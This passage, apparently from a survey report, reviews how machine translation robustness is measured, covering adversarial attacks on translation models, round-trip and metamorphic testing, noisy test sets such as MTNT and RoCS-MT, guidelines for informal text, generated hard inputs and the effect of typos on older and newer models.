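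For targeted attacks, a dictionary can help by showing whether the attack inserted or deleted the source word that corresponds to the targeted word. *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation* counts such successes as invalid, because the translation should change when that word does. On English–Chinese news, Seq2Sick forced a chosen word into 59% of translations, but 44% of those successes were invalid, which leaves a valid success rate of about 33%. For attacks that remove a word from the translation, between 61% and 68% of successes were invalid. Even replacing 30% of the tokens at random "succeeded" on 54% of sentences.

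The remedy is to forbid the attacker from editing the source word whose translation they want to remove. The altered sentence must also be fluent, and because changing a word's neighbours can change its sense, none of the word's dictionary translations may appear in the output. Random replacement then succeeded only 11% of the time against the same Transformer, so the earlier success rates were inflated. An attack designed for the new rule still reached 73%, which shows that the model does have a weakness.

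### Translating back into the source language

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, object to judging the translation of an edited sentence against the original sentence's reference translation at all. In one of their examples, an edit to a Chinese sentence replaces "high and new technologies" with a word for high-level leadership. The model translates the new word correctly, yet BLEU against the old reference falls from 39.2 to 2.9. The comparison can also miss a real error. In October 2020, Google translated "John Biden just win the election" into Chinese correctly, but gave exactly the same translation when "lost" replaced "win". Comparing the second output with the old reference would show no error, although the output means the opposite of the input.

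Their solution is round-trip translation. Let f be the attacked model and g a second model that translates back into the source language. The effect of an attack is

E(x, x′) = S(x, g(f(x))) − S(x′, g(f(x′)))

where S is a similarity score, in their case BLEU. Each sentence is compared with its own round trip, so no reference translation is necessary. If the original comes back with a BLEU of 60 and the perturbed sentence with a BLEU of 15, the effect is 45 points, or 75% of the original score. In the election example, the Chinese for "won" returns as "won", which doesn't match "lost", and the error shows up. Subtracting the perturbed score from the clean one also cancels any mistakes that the backward model makes equally on both sentences.

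It does not cancel mistakes that the edit itself provokes in the backward model. Zhang and colleagues used the measure to guide WSLS, their word-replacement attack, which changes 20% of the words. Against a Chinese–English Transformer, the round-trip score lost 57.5 of its 62.1 points, and against the system that won the English–German task at WMT in 2019 it lost 54.6 of 61.9. There are reasons to doubt that the forward translations were as bad as this suggests:

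- The search picks whichever replacement lowers the round-trip score most, so it rewards sentences that confuse the backward model as much as sentences that confuse the attacked one.
- The backward model for Chinese had trained on the same test sentences that the attack started from. It would restore those originals unusually well and the altered versions less well, even after a perfect forward translation. The German backward model had trained only on other years' test sentences, and the relative drop there was nearly as large, so this can't be the main explanation.
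- If every fifth word returns as a synonym, only one in five of the four-word sequences that BLEU counts survives.

A backward model can also hide an error. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of machinery manuals, describes an early experiment in which the idiom "tit for tat" was translated badly but the backward translation was perfect. Findings like this led researchers to reject round trips in 2005 and 2006, partly because BLEU scores for the forward translation and the round trip hardly correlated. *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (2020) attributes some of the weak correlation to BLEU, since a later reassessment with human ratings found a significant positive correlation. Even with better measures, a round trip doesn't show which of the two translations is wrong. *SemMT* (2020) examined 500 English–Chinese–English round trips and found that 265 contained a mistranslation,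 but people had to read both halves to find which was wrong.

Language models have made round trips popular again. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, used them to score three recent models, each with and without extended reasoning. The resulting ranking of the six systems had a correlation of 0.94 with user ratings. The method therefore looks good for ranking systems, though it was tested on few of them, but judging individual sentences is harder. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) used back-translation to choose which of 3,000 English translations from Pali a person should review. The fifth of the sample with the worst round trips contained 67% of the major errors. Only 23% of the translations in that fifth had a major error, compared with about 7% of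 the whole sample, so a bad round trip was informative but usually a false alarm. Evaluating an attack requires showing that a particular sentence made the model fail, and a round trip is weak evidence of that.

When one language model translates in both directions, as in the benchmark *M-GATE* (2026), the score measures the two translations together. If the model mistranslates a word the same way in both directions, it could restore the original, and the score would not show the mistake.

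### Comparing models under the same noise

The problem of changed meaning shrinks when the aim is to compare models instead of attacks. If every model receives the same misspelt sentences, an accidental change of meaning affects all of them. Niu, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation*, define robustness as a ratio:

robustness = quality of the translations of the noisy text / quality of the translations of the clean text

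Suppose one model falls from 40 BLEU to 38 under noise while another stays at 37. Their ratios of noisy to clean score are 0.95 and 1.00. The second model is more robust, but the first is still the better choice for translating noisy text because it scores higher there. The ratio measures sensitivity to noise, so it should be reported with the absolute score. It also depends on how much noise the experimenter adds. Peters and Martins later used the slope of COMET as noise increases instead.

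The other measure, consistency, needs no reference translation. It is the harmonic mean of two BLEU scores, one comparing the model's translation of the noisy text against its translation of the clean text, and the other doing the reverse. A model can be robust without being consistent, since it may translate the noisy text into different but equally good words. In practice, robustness and consistency were strongly correlated, at 0.91 to 0.98 within each language pair.

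Niu and colleagues applied both measures to subword regularisation, which varies how words split into tokens during training so that the model learns to cope with unusual pieces. They compared ordinary byte-pair encoding with two such methods, BPE-dropout and SentencePiece sampling. For English–German, with each word having a 10% chance of a misspelling, they found:

| Method | BLEU, clean | BLEU, misspelt | Robustness | Consistency |
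|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 39.7 | 29.4 | 74.0% | 60.6 |
| SentencePiece sampling | 39.9 | 31.9 | 80.0% | 66.4 |
| BPE-dropout | 39.7 | 33.1 | 83.6% | 70.7 |

The clean scores are nearly equal, so a test on clean text would have missed the difference. BPE-dropout also had the highest robustness in nearly all the other comparisons, which covered changes of letter case and English paired with French, Finnish and Japanese. However, the better ratio on artificial typos did not carry over to comments and reviews written by users, where neither method consistently improved on byte-pair encoding. Niu and colleagues suggest that this is because the training data already contained the common natural misspellings.

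### Small edits, large errors and averages

Another way to avoid arguing about meaning is to change it so that the matching change in the translation is obvious. In *The Unreasonable Volatility of Neural Machine Translation Models*, Fadaee and Monz (2020) deleted a common adverb, raised a number by up to five, inserted a common word that fits the context, or swapped "he" and "she". A good translation should change in the corresponding place and hardly anywhere else. Fadaee and Monz had a recurrent network and a Transformer translate 10,000 such variations of German and English news sentences.

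Most translations changed only slightly, but 18% of the recurrent model's and 13% of the Transformer's changed substantially. One German sentence described an accident involving a coach with 43 senior citizens on board. Changing the number to 45 led one of the two models to produce "a 45-year-old coach as a passenger". In another sentence, deleting "sehr" (very) before "bescheiden" (modest) changed a word elsewhere in the translation from "relieved" to "easier".

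Annotators examined 400 randomly chosen cases and found that translation quality changed in 26% of variations for the recurrent model and 19% for the Transformer. The altered sentence sometimes received the better translation, so these are not quite error rates. Still, in about a fifth of cases the Transformer translated one of two nearly identical sentences worse than the other. No attacker had searched for these edits, and they contained no misspellings.

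Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev (2023), in *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks*, reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They attacked Marian and mBART50 and concluded that the translation changes only in proportion to the source text. Their test resembles that of Michel and colleagues, except that they compare M(x′) with M(x) instead of with a reference translation. They subtract the similarity of the two translations from the similarity of the two source texts, so a positive difference means that the output changed more than the input. These are the differences at each attack's best setting:

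| Measure of similarity | Attack guided by predicted BLEU | Gradient attack | Letter and word noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| chrF | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Paraphrase similarity (neural) | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| BERTScore (neural) | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The translation lost about as much as the source text did on the neural measures, which compare vectors that represent meaning, but it lost more on BLEU and chrF under every attack. The larger loss could reflect real errors or grammar, because the gradient attack was tested on translation into Russian, where one new word can change the endings of others around it. The evidence for strict proportionality therefore depends on the choice of measure.

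Swapped characters were the exception. When the noise turned "Cars get many more miles to the gallon" into "arCs egt myna emro ielsm to het gllnoa", the model copied most of the gibberish instead of translating it. Michel and colleagues had found the same pattern four years earlier, when letter swaps were the only attack that consistently damaged the translation more than the source text. The agreement between the studies makes it more believable that many reported successes of word-replacement attacks come from changes to the source text's meaning.

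The volatility result is compatible with all this because Burnyshev and colleagues report averages. If 100 edited sentences each lose 17% of their similarity to the original, and 80 of their translations lose 5% while the other 20 lose 65%, the average loss in the translations is also 17%. The damage is then proportional on average, but a fifth of the translations are badly wrong. For someone who relies on a single translation, the frequency and size of the worst errors matter more than the average.

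### Should a model repair a scrambled sentence?

All these measures depend on knowing the right response to a perturbation. For a typo this is usually known, since the writer meant the correctly spelt word. The right response to a change in word order is less clear. If the source text reads "the man bit the dog", a model that writes the more likely "the dog bit the man" has wrongly corrected a valid sentence.

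In *Sometimes We Want Translationese*, Parthasarathi, Sinha and colleagues (2021) use "robustness" for a model's tendency to repair its input and "faithfulness" for its tendency to reproduce the input as it stands. They scrambled English sentences in 16 ways, from reversing the words to swapping nouns with verbs, and translated them into seven languages with OPUS models. They scored robustness by comparing the output with the ordinary reference translation, and faithfulness by comparing it with the reference translation scrambled in the same way.

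Robustness was generally higher than faithfulness for every kind of scrambling and in every language. The models repaired sentences most readily when only function words such as "to" and "a" had moved, and reproduced the disorder most often when the whole sentence was reversed. The comparison is somewhat biased against faithfulness, though. If an English sentence and its Japanese reference translation are both shuffled at random, even a perfect word-for-word translation of the scrambled English will rarely match the scrambled Japanese.

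The better behaviour depends on the use. A traveller who mistypes a question wants it repaired, but a language learner may want to see the mistakes carried over, and a translator of poetry may want to keep an unusual word order. Users of the OPUS models could not choose between these behaviours, but language models take instructions. Skorobogat and colleagues report that frontier models told to translate faithfully reproduce awkward phrasing. A robustness test on such a model therefore has to specify what the model was asked to do, because the instruction can determine whether an output counts as a success.

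### Finding errors by comparing related sentences

Software engineers often have to test programs when nobody knows the correct output. They usually use metamorphic testing, which checks whether the outputs for related inputs are related as they should be. An attack on a translation model usually has to preserve the meaning of the source sentence, but a metamorphic test can change the meaning if the structure of the translation should stay the same.

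*Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* (He, Meister and Su, 2019) describes a program that replaces one noun or adjective at a time with words that BERT predicts for that position. The program has all the versions translated, parses the translations, and counts how often each grammatical relation occurs. The distance between two translations is the sum of the absolute differences in these counts. If the original's translation has three modifiers and one subject and a variant's has two of each, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. When the distance exceeds a threshold, the program reports a suspected error. Google correctly translated "I live on campus with smart people" into Chinese, as well as the version with "cute people", but it translated the version with "tall people" as a sentence meaning "I live on campus, I am tall".

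From 200 English news sentences, the method found 64 real problems in Google's translations and 70 in Bing's. In one serious error, Bing reduced "lying to Congress", a crime, to "lying". About 70% of the method's reports were correct, and the false alarms are often acceptable when the alternative is to commission reference translations. However, the 70% figure uses a generous definition of correct, which counts a report if either the original sentence or the variant is mistranslated. Google's translations of the original sentences alone contained 55 distinct errors, so the method may owe some of its accuracy to sentences that the services translated badly anyway. He and colleagues did not report how often a randomly chosen sentence contained an error, which would show how much the comparison adds.

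*Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* (2020) uses a different relation, that a noun phrase should have a similar translation wherever it occurs. It found 123 erroneous translations from Google and 142 from Bing. Both methods miss errors that a model makes consistently. If a service always mistranslates a drug name, for example, its translations of the related sentences will still agree.

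The approach now extends to language models in general. In *LLMORPH*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) ran more than 561,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, using 36 relations such as "a paraphrase of the input should leave the answer unchanged". A companion overview, *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), notes that false alarms are hard to avoid because language is ambiguous.

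## Which models and texts are translation robustness tests run on?

Most of the attacks and tests described so far used small translation models and well-edited prose, mainly news. People who rely on machine translation tend to use larger systems and also translate messages, reviews and comments. A success rate measured on one combination of model and text may not hold for another.

### The models

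| Kind of model | Examples | What a test on it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks | The letter-based model of Ebrahimi and colleagues, the word-based one that Seq2Sick attacked | How later designs behave |
| Transformers for one language pair | Marian, OPUS-MT | Whether much more training data would remove the weakness |
| Multilingual Transformers | mBART50 (50 languages), NLLB (200 languages) | How a model that follows instructions behaves |
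| Language models with public weights | Tower, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek | Whether the strongest commercial models share the weakness |
| Commercial systems | GPT, Gemini, Google Translate | Why the model fails, since outsiders can't read its parameters |

The models that attack papers call "Marian", "OPUS" or "Helsinki" usually belong to the same family, OPUS-MT, which the University of Helsinki trained with the Marian software. These models are free, small enough to run thousands of times in a search, and open to white-box attack. NLLB ("No Language Left Behind", from Meta) is larger, and recent tests use versions with 600 million and 3.3 billion parameters.

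How effective a remedy looks can depend on the model it is tested on. *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (Li, Michel and colleagues, 2019) describes a WMT contest in which 11 teams translated Reddit comments. The best system beat the organisers' baseline, a recurrent network, by 22.33 BLEU. But a Transformer from Charles University in Prague was more than 10 BLEU ahead of the baseline before the team had trained it on any Reddit text. Training on Reddit text then added only about 2 BLEU to the Transformer, compared with about 8 for the recurrent baseline.

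Tests of language models lag behind the models people use. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna et al., 2026) scored 29 systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on difficult texts. Neither this benchmark nor the 2026 studies that search for difficult texts used GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable, the newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

### The texts

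An experimenter can add errors to clean text or collect text that already contains them. With added errors, the experimenter knows what the writer meant and how many errors there are. Collected text contains the errors people really make, but it also differs from news in topic, slang and tone, and any of these differences can lower a model's score.

| Test set | Origin | Size | Languages | Noise |
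|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT news | News articles | Up to about 3,000 segments per language pair | Vary by year, mostly paired with English | Very little |
| TED | Transcripts of talks | 1,982 segments in one common version | Many, paired with English | Almost none; experimenters add it |
| FLORES-200 | Sentences from Wikimedia sites | 1,012 in the usual test portion | About 200 | None; experimenters add it |
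| MTNT | Reddit comments | 1,002–1,022 sentences per direction | English to and from French and Japanese | Misspellings, slang, emojis, swearing |
| WMT 2019 robustness task | New Reddit comments | 1,111–1,401 per direction | As MTNT | As MTNT |
| WMT 2020 robustness task | Wikipedia editors' comments | 1,098 and 1,100 | English to German and Japanese | Abuse, idioms, emojis |
| | Reddit comments | 1,376 and 997 | English to Japanese and back | As MTNT |
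| | Sentences read aloud by volunteers | 5,609 | German to English | Unfamiliar kind of text |
| RoCS-MT | Reddit posts | 1,922 sentences | English to French, German, Czech, Ukrainian and Russian | Phonetic spellings, acronyms, odd capitals and punctuation |

Researchers often use the two kinds together. *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations* (2021), for instance, takes its main results from the TED set and adds MTNT for natural noise. (FLORES-200 comes up again with the effects of typing errors.)

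Michel and Neubig (2018) used commercial spelling and grammar checkers to count errors, and found 0.21 misspellings per 100 words in English news, 0.62 in a WMT set of online news discussions and 2.18 in MTNT, their dataset of Reddit comments. An MTNT sentence has about 16 words, so roughly one sentence in three contains a misspelling. Artificial noise is usually much denser. Niu and colleagues gave each word a 10% chance of a misspelling in their English–German test, nearly five times the MTNT rate, and Ebrahimi and colleagues changed a letter in every word, about 46 times the MTNT rate. A model can therefore fail badly on such text and still translate most Reddit comments adequately.

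MTNT also measures more than spelling. Michel and Neubig kept English and French comments that contained at least one word absent from a large body of clean text and that a language model trained on that text assigned a very low probability. They then dropped the most improbable comments to remove content such as pictures drawn in punctuation. But a correctly spelt comment can also be improbable because it contains Reddit jargon such as "upvote". As Peters and Martins point out, no cleaned version of the MTNT source texts exists, so it is hard to tell how much of a low score comes from noise.

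*RoCS-MT* (Bawden and Sagot, 2023) was designed to be more demanding, and it pairs each original sentence with one that Bawden corrected by hand, so "btw I wud prefer them rlly quick" goes with "By the way, I would prefer them really quick." If a model translates the corrected sentence well and the original badly, the non-standard writing is the likely cause. Bawden and Sagot found posts by searching for forms such as "ppl" and "gr8", filtered them with a classifier, and chose passages by hand. Non-standard capitals and non-standard punctuation each occur in over half the sentences. Phonetic spellings such as "wot" for "what" occur in 268 sentences and ordinary spelling errors in 261. Bawden and Sagot left out insulting posts and posts about subjects such as suicide and drug addiction. That is understandable in a public dataset, but mistranslating a message about suicide could do more harm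 than mistranslating most of the sentences they kept.

For the 2020 robustness task, Specia, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Findings of the WMT 2020 Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness*, deliberately looked for dangerous material. They started with about 17,000 comments by Wikipedia editors, of which some 7,000 carried labels such as "threat" or "insult", and translated them all with one in-house model. They then grouped the comments by likely source of trouble:

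- abusive words that appear only in the translation;
- names that go missing or change type;
- a sentiment score that flips from very positive to very negative, or the reverse;
- a different number of emojis;
- an idiom in the source text.

The test set draws equally on the five groups. The comments were selected partly using one model's output, so the set may be unfairly hard for that model and others like it. Specia and colleagues recommend using several models to select comments in future.

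The same task included a human check for errors with serious consequences, which BLEU does not distinguish from other errors. Professional translators rated 400 translations from each system for each test set on a scale of 1 to 5. For any translation rated below 3, they also said whether it contained a critical error, such as a safety risk, a reversed negation or a changed number.

"Robustness" has a broader meaning in the 2020 task than in most attack papers. The German sentences that volunteers read aloud average under eight words and were chosen because the competing systems had not trained on similar text. One team reported that its models did better on the task's noisy sets than on the standard news set. Unusual text is therefore not always harder to translate, and comparing scores between test sets is a poor way to measure the effect of noise.

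### Why most tests involve English

Zouhar and colleagues collected 3,456 examples from volunteers, who could submit any language. The examples cover 109 languages, but 87% have English as the source or target. German is the second most common language, with 354 examples, while 31 languages have only one each. Excluding English, 59% of the language entries belong to the two groups of languages with the most digital text.

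One reason is that noisy English is easy to find. Michel and Neubig collected enough English for MTNT from three days of Reddit comments, but for Japanese they had to search selected communities over several months. The tools also work best in English. Michel and Neubig checked English with Grammarly, but found no equivalent for French and Japanese, so they used Microsoft Word. Word seems to count proper nouns as misspellings in French, which helps explain why French news appears to have 2.8 errors per 100 words, more than English Reddit. Researchers who want to create attacks in French or Telugu would also need a word list, a grammar classifier and a good similarity measure for that language.

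As a result, most tests measure how models handle errors typical of alphabetic writing. Japanese writers usually type a word's sound and pick the characters from a menu, so a slip can produce a real but wrong character. One example in MTNT replaces 除く ("to exclude") with 覗く ("to peek"), which is pronounced the same way. Tests that delete or swap letters don't include this kind of error, and a spellchecker would probably miss it.

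### Should a translation keep the slang?

When a source text says "OMG it's terriblyyy funny!", a translator can write a neutral sentence or look for an equally informal one. Both may be good translations, but a reference translation commits to one of them. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025), in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, compared the instructions behind four sets of informal text: RoCS-MT, FooTweets (English tweets about the 2014 football World Cup, translated into German), and the French–English sets MMTC and PFSMB. They identified twelve features of informal writing on which translators need guidance. Here are six of them, where "match" means finding an equivalent in the other language, such as French "MDR" for "LOL":

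| Feature of the source text | RoCS-MT | FooTweets | MMTC | PFSMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Lengthened words ("gooooaaal") | Correct | Match | Match | Match |
| Short forms ("gonna", "u") | Correct | Correct | Correct | Match |
| Acronyms ("TBH") | Expand if natural | Expand if natural | Match | Match |
| Hashtags | Copy | Copy | Match | Match if part of the sentence |
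| Odd punctuation | Correct | Copy | Copy | Copy |

The translations in all four sets correct spelling and grammar, but they differ in style. Bawden and Sagot had their translators write standard language because writing nonstandard language involves arbitrary choices, such as which letters of the French word to misspell. They acknowledge that, as a result, a system that reproduces the informality of the source may score too low. MTNT is absent from the comparison because its creators gave no details of their instructions to translators, so it is unclear which style an MTNT score favors.

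Nishimwe and colleagues then measured the effect of instructions by asking three language models to translate each set with no guidelines, with that set's own guidelines, and with the other sets' guidelines. The effect was clearest on MMTC, where many tweets begin with a list of usernames. Google's Gemma-2-9B left these names out by default and scored well below NLLB, which copied them. When told to keep them, Gemma gained up to about 9 points out of 100 on COMET and matched NLLB. A researcher who saw only the first scores would have concluded that NLLB, the older model, was better at translating tweets.

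On RoCS-MT, Gemma's score fell when it followed the guidelines of any of the other three sets, although those translations may have suited a reader who wanted the original tone. RoCS-MT's own guidelines changed the score by only 0.21 points, probably because Gemma already tends to write standard language. The other two models' results were harder to interpret because Tower-7B mostly ignored the guidelines and Llama-3.1-8B refused to translate some texts that it treated as offensive. Llama's refusals rose to as many as 8% on two of the sets when it was told to preserve swearing. Refusals lower the average score, as bad translations do, so a low score may reflect a model's safety rules rather than a weakness against noise.

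Individual scores can also be misleading. Without guidelines, Gemma translated "terriblyyy funny" as "terriblyyy drôle", leaving a word untranslated, and scored 60. With guidelines, it wrote "terrible tellement drôle", which is not correct French, but scored 84.

When style doesn't matter, Nishimwe and colleagues suggest using several references of varying formality, or quality estimation, which needs no reference. The quality estimation model they tried scored most styles similarly but tended to score the least standard one lower. When style does matter, they propose giving the same guidelines to the translator and to a language model that judges the result. References can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to slang. For example, a French or Czech sentence may have to show the speaker's gender where the English "I" does not. *RoCS-MT v2 at WMT 2025* (Bawden and Sagot, 2025) corrected some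 of the references and added alternatives for different genders.

### Using a search to make harder tests

Current systems get nearly identical scores on many ordinary test sets, which makes it hard to rank them or find their remaining faults. Researchers have therefore adapted the search methods used in attacks to produce harder source texts. These searches need an estimate of how difficult a text is to translate. Some estimators translate the text and score the result with quality estimation. Others, such as Sentinel, use only the source text. Sentinel was trained on human ratings of translations to predict how well a text is likely to be translated, so a low score marks a difficult text.

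*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* presents a method called Adversarial Translation Optimization (ATO). It starts from a real English sentence, uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, and keeps a beam of about 50 candidate sentences. The search minimises

D + 20 × L_grammar + 50 × L_spread

where D is the Sentinel score, L_grammar is high when a classifier considers the sentence ungrammatical, and L_spread is high when a candidate differs from the average of the beam. In the stronger version of ATO, the search may use fragments of words and usually produces nonsense. A second search then makes the nonsense more fluent by choosing tokens that a large language model finds more probable.

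Nothing in the formula compares the new sentence with the original. L_spread only keeps the candidates similar to one another, and they can all drift away together. The published example shows how far this can go:

| Stage | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today. |
| After the first search | bone sensitive shopping duo frontd its maya at keeping GMT today. |
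| After the second search | That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today. |

Correct translations of the first and last sentences would have almost nothing in common. ATO therefore measures how well a model translates difficult text rather than how stable it is under small changes.

The stronger version lowered the average xCOMET score, used here to estimate quality without a reference translation, from 0.93 to 0.82. This average covers 200 source texts, five target languages and three models (NLLB, TranslateGemma and Gemini-3-Flash). The score fell by 0.13 for NLLB and 0.11 for Gemini-3-Flash, so by this measure the texts were nearly as hard for the newer model as for the older one. Asking a language model to swap two words for harder ones lowered the average to 0.86.

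The human ratings are less encouraging. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings of NLLB's translation quality fell from 3.8 to 3.4, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. Ratings of the English texts fell much further, from 4.0 to 2.4 for grammaticality and from 4.4 to 2.8 for plausibility. Replacing words with random common ones lowered xCOMET to about 0.75, further than ATO did, so it is easy to get a low score if the text doesn't have to make sense. ATO's contribution depends on its texts being more natural than random ones, and raters found them much less natural than the originals.

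### Training a model to write difficult text

*Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* trains Llama-3.1-8B to rewrite source texts. The model writes several versions of each text, and each version receives a reward. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If three rewrites receive 1.2, 0.6 and 0.0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.6, and the results are +1, 0 and −1. Training then makes the first rewrite more likely and the last one less likely.

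The largest part of the reward is five times the drop in estimated translation quality, limited to between −2 and 2. In the version that worked best, the estimate is an average over Italian translations by NLLB and an OPUS-MT model. For example, one source text describes a rebranding as "another valiant attempt to flog poshness to the little people", and the rewrite calls it "another swell shot at slumming it with the common folk". The average quality estimate fell from 0.59 to 0.495, so this part of the reward is 5 × 0.095, or about 0.48.

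Smaller rewards encourage correct grammar, similar length and similar meaning. The reward for meaning is +0.5 if the embeddings of the two texts have a similarity of at least 0.70, and −0.5 otherwise, with a weight of 0.8. Falling below the threshold reduces the total reward by 0.8, which the model can offset by lowering the quality estimate by another 0.16. An earlier version gave higher rewards for closer similarity, but the model then made only tiny edits. The rewrite in the example shows the effect of the looser rule, since selling luxury to ordinary people is nearly the opposite of slumming it with them.

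On the WMT 2025 texts, the average COMET-based estimate fell from 0.63 to 0.48. When the same Llama model was given the same instructions without the training, the estimate was 0.64. Ten native German speakers also rated German translations by NLLB, although the training had used only Italian. Translation quality fell from 56.5 to 41.3 out of 100, while the naturalness of the English fell from 67.1 to 60.0 and its grammaticality from 69.8 to 67.1. These ratings are better evidence than those for ATO, because they fell much more for the translations than for the source texts. However, the rewrites were tested only on NLLB and OPUS-MT. They may be much easier for a current language model, which is more likely to translate "slumming it" correctly.

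The results also depended on the choice of estimator. When the experimenters trained the rewriter with Sentinel instead, the Sentinel score improved as intended, but the COMET-based estimate rose slightly, to 0.66. The rewriter had learned to write very long sentences, which Sentinel rated as difficult but which NLLB and OPUS-MT translated no worse according to the COMET-based estimate.

Even the better version failed when trained too long. A text about Guinness ends with "Cheers to that!", which became "Raise a glass to that!" after 2,000 steps and "high-five to that!" after 2,500. After 3,000 steps the whole text was "high-five" repeated. The quality estimates kept falling, so by its main measure the rewriter was still improving. The experimenters avoided this failure by using the model from step 2,000, which they chose by monitoring naturalness, grammar and repeated phrases as well as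 difficulty.

### Asking people for difficult text

Zouhar and colleagues consider generated texts too unnatural and collect examples from people instead. A contributor submits a text with a correct translation and writes rules that any good translation must satisfy. One English example is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record", and the rule is that the Czech translation must not use the feminine word for "nurse". An example enters the benchmark only if at least eight of ten systems break a rule and a reviewer agrees that an expert could translate it. A language model then checks new translations against the rules, which is easier than judging them unaided because the rule points to the likely mistake.

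Google's Gemma 4 checked translations of 911 of the hardest texts. Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied all the rules on 43.7% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 34.5% and Google Translate on 2.9%. When Gemma 4 rated the translations without any rules, it gave GPT-5.6 Sol 87.3 out of 100 and the human translations 78.3. Most of the 29 systems were not used to select the examples, so selection alone can't explain their low pass rates.

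However, the rules may exaggerate how much some errors matter to readers. In a smaller study, bilingual annotators who had not seen the rules scored the human translations 81.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77.0. After reading the rules, they scored the human translations 90.8 and Gemini's 68.1. Some annotators may have overlooked real errors at first, while others may have noticed them but thought them minor.

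## How much do typing errors and informal writing harm translation?

Most errors in source texts are accidental, and for several years researchers believed that ordinary typos were enough to ruin a neural translation. Much of the evidence came from one experiment in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017), which used three recurrent models to translate TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. Nematus reads subword tokens, char2char reads and writes single characters, and charCNN builds each word's vector from its letters.

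In separate tests they swapped two adjacent letters inside each word of four or more letters, replaced one letter in each word with its neighbour on the keyboard, or shuffled all the letters of every word. They also collected real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit histories and language learners' essays, and inserted one wherever the text contained a word on their list. These are some of the BLEU scores:

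| Model and source language | Clean | Letter swaps | Keyboard errors | Shuffled letters | Real misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN, French | 42.5 | 10.5 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 17.4 |
| charCNN, German | 34.8 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 14.0 |
| char2char, German | 30.0 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 12.7 |
| Nematus, German | 34.2 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 10.7 |
| Nematus, Czech | 29.7 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 11.9 |

Reading single characters gave char2char little protection, and it lost four-fifths of its score when letters were swapped. Belinkov and Bisk had real misspellings for only 40% to 51% of the words in the test sets, whereas the keyboard errors affected every word, which may be why real misspellings look like the mildest kind of error. In early 2018, Google Translate lost more than half its score to the real misspellings in all three languages. A German speaker had no trouble translating a paragraph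 of scrambled German that char2char turned into repetitive text about "the most important features of the Cambridge Universtten".

### The same test on newer models

Peters and Martins ran a similar test on larger models and found much smaller losses. They put one kind of typing error at a time into 10% to 100% of the words in FLORES-200. The errors were swapping two adjacent letters, dropping a letter, doubling a letter, and hitting a neighbouring key. They translated between English and German, French, Korean and Portuguese, in both directions, with four systems: OPUS models of 74 to 235 million parameters, the 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB, Tower (a 7-billion-parameter language model tuned for translation) and GPT-3.5.

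To reduce each series of scores to one number, they fitted a straight line. Let C(p) be the COMET score when a share p of the words contains an error. The COMET-slope is the number b that best fits

C(p) − C(0) ≈ b × p

The line has to pass through zero, because a model loses nothing when the text has no errors. Least squares then gives

b = Σ p × (C(p) − C(0)) / Σ p²

Suppose a model loses 2 points with errors in 20% of the words, 8 points at 50% and 24 points at 100%. The slope is −(0.4 + 4 + 24) / (0.04 + 0.25 + 1), or −22.0, which means the model would lose an estimated 22 points if every word contained an error. The noisiest texts influence the line most, and here it predicts a loss of 4.4 points at 20%, when the real loss was 2.

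On clean English–French text, the four systems scored between 87.7 and 88.8. Their slopes were very different:

| Error | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters swapped | −71.02 | −21.81 | −18.70 | −4.46 |
| Letter dropped | −64.33 | −21.56 | −18.64 | −7.32 |
| Letter doubled | −47.42 | −3.60 | −2.88 | −1.32 |
| Neighbouring key | −73.35 | −25.07 | −27.13 | −8.17 |

On these lines, OPUS scores about 80.6 and GPT-3.5 88.4 with a swap in every tenth word. With a swap in every word, OPUS would fall to 16.7 and GPT-3.5 only to 84.4. Michel and Neubig found about two misspellings per 100 words on Reddit. At that rate, OPUS would lose roughly 1.5 points and GPT-3.5 about 0.1, though these estimates are rough because the lightest noise in the experiment was 10%. As a rule of thumb, Nishimwe and colleagues treat differences of more than half a COMET point as meaningful, so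 typos at this rate probably harmed OPUS, the older model, somewhat and GPT-3.5 very little.

GPT-3.5's lead almost disappeared when the source text was Korean. Its slope for swaps was −4.36 from German into English but −20.89 from Korean, close to NLLB's −22.89. A good result on misspelt English or German is therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle other languages, especially those with different scripts.

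A smaller loss can also be harder to notice. Peters and Martins used GPT-2, a language model, to measure the fluency of English translations of misspelt French. NLLB's translations became less accurate as the misspellings increased, with a slope of −20.75 for swaps, but they remained fluent, so someone who can't read the French has no sign that anything went wrong.

### Why some models cope better

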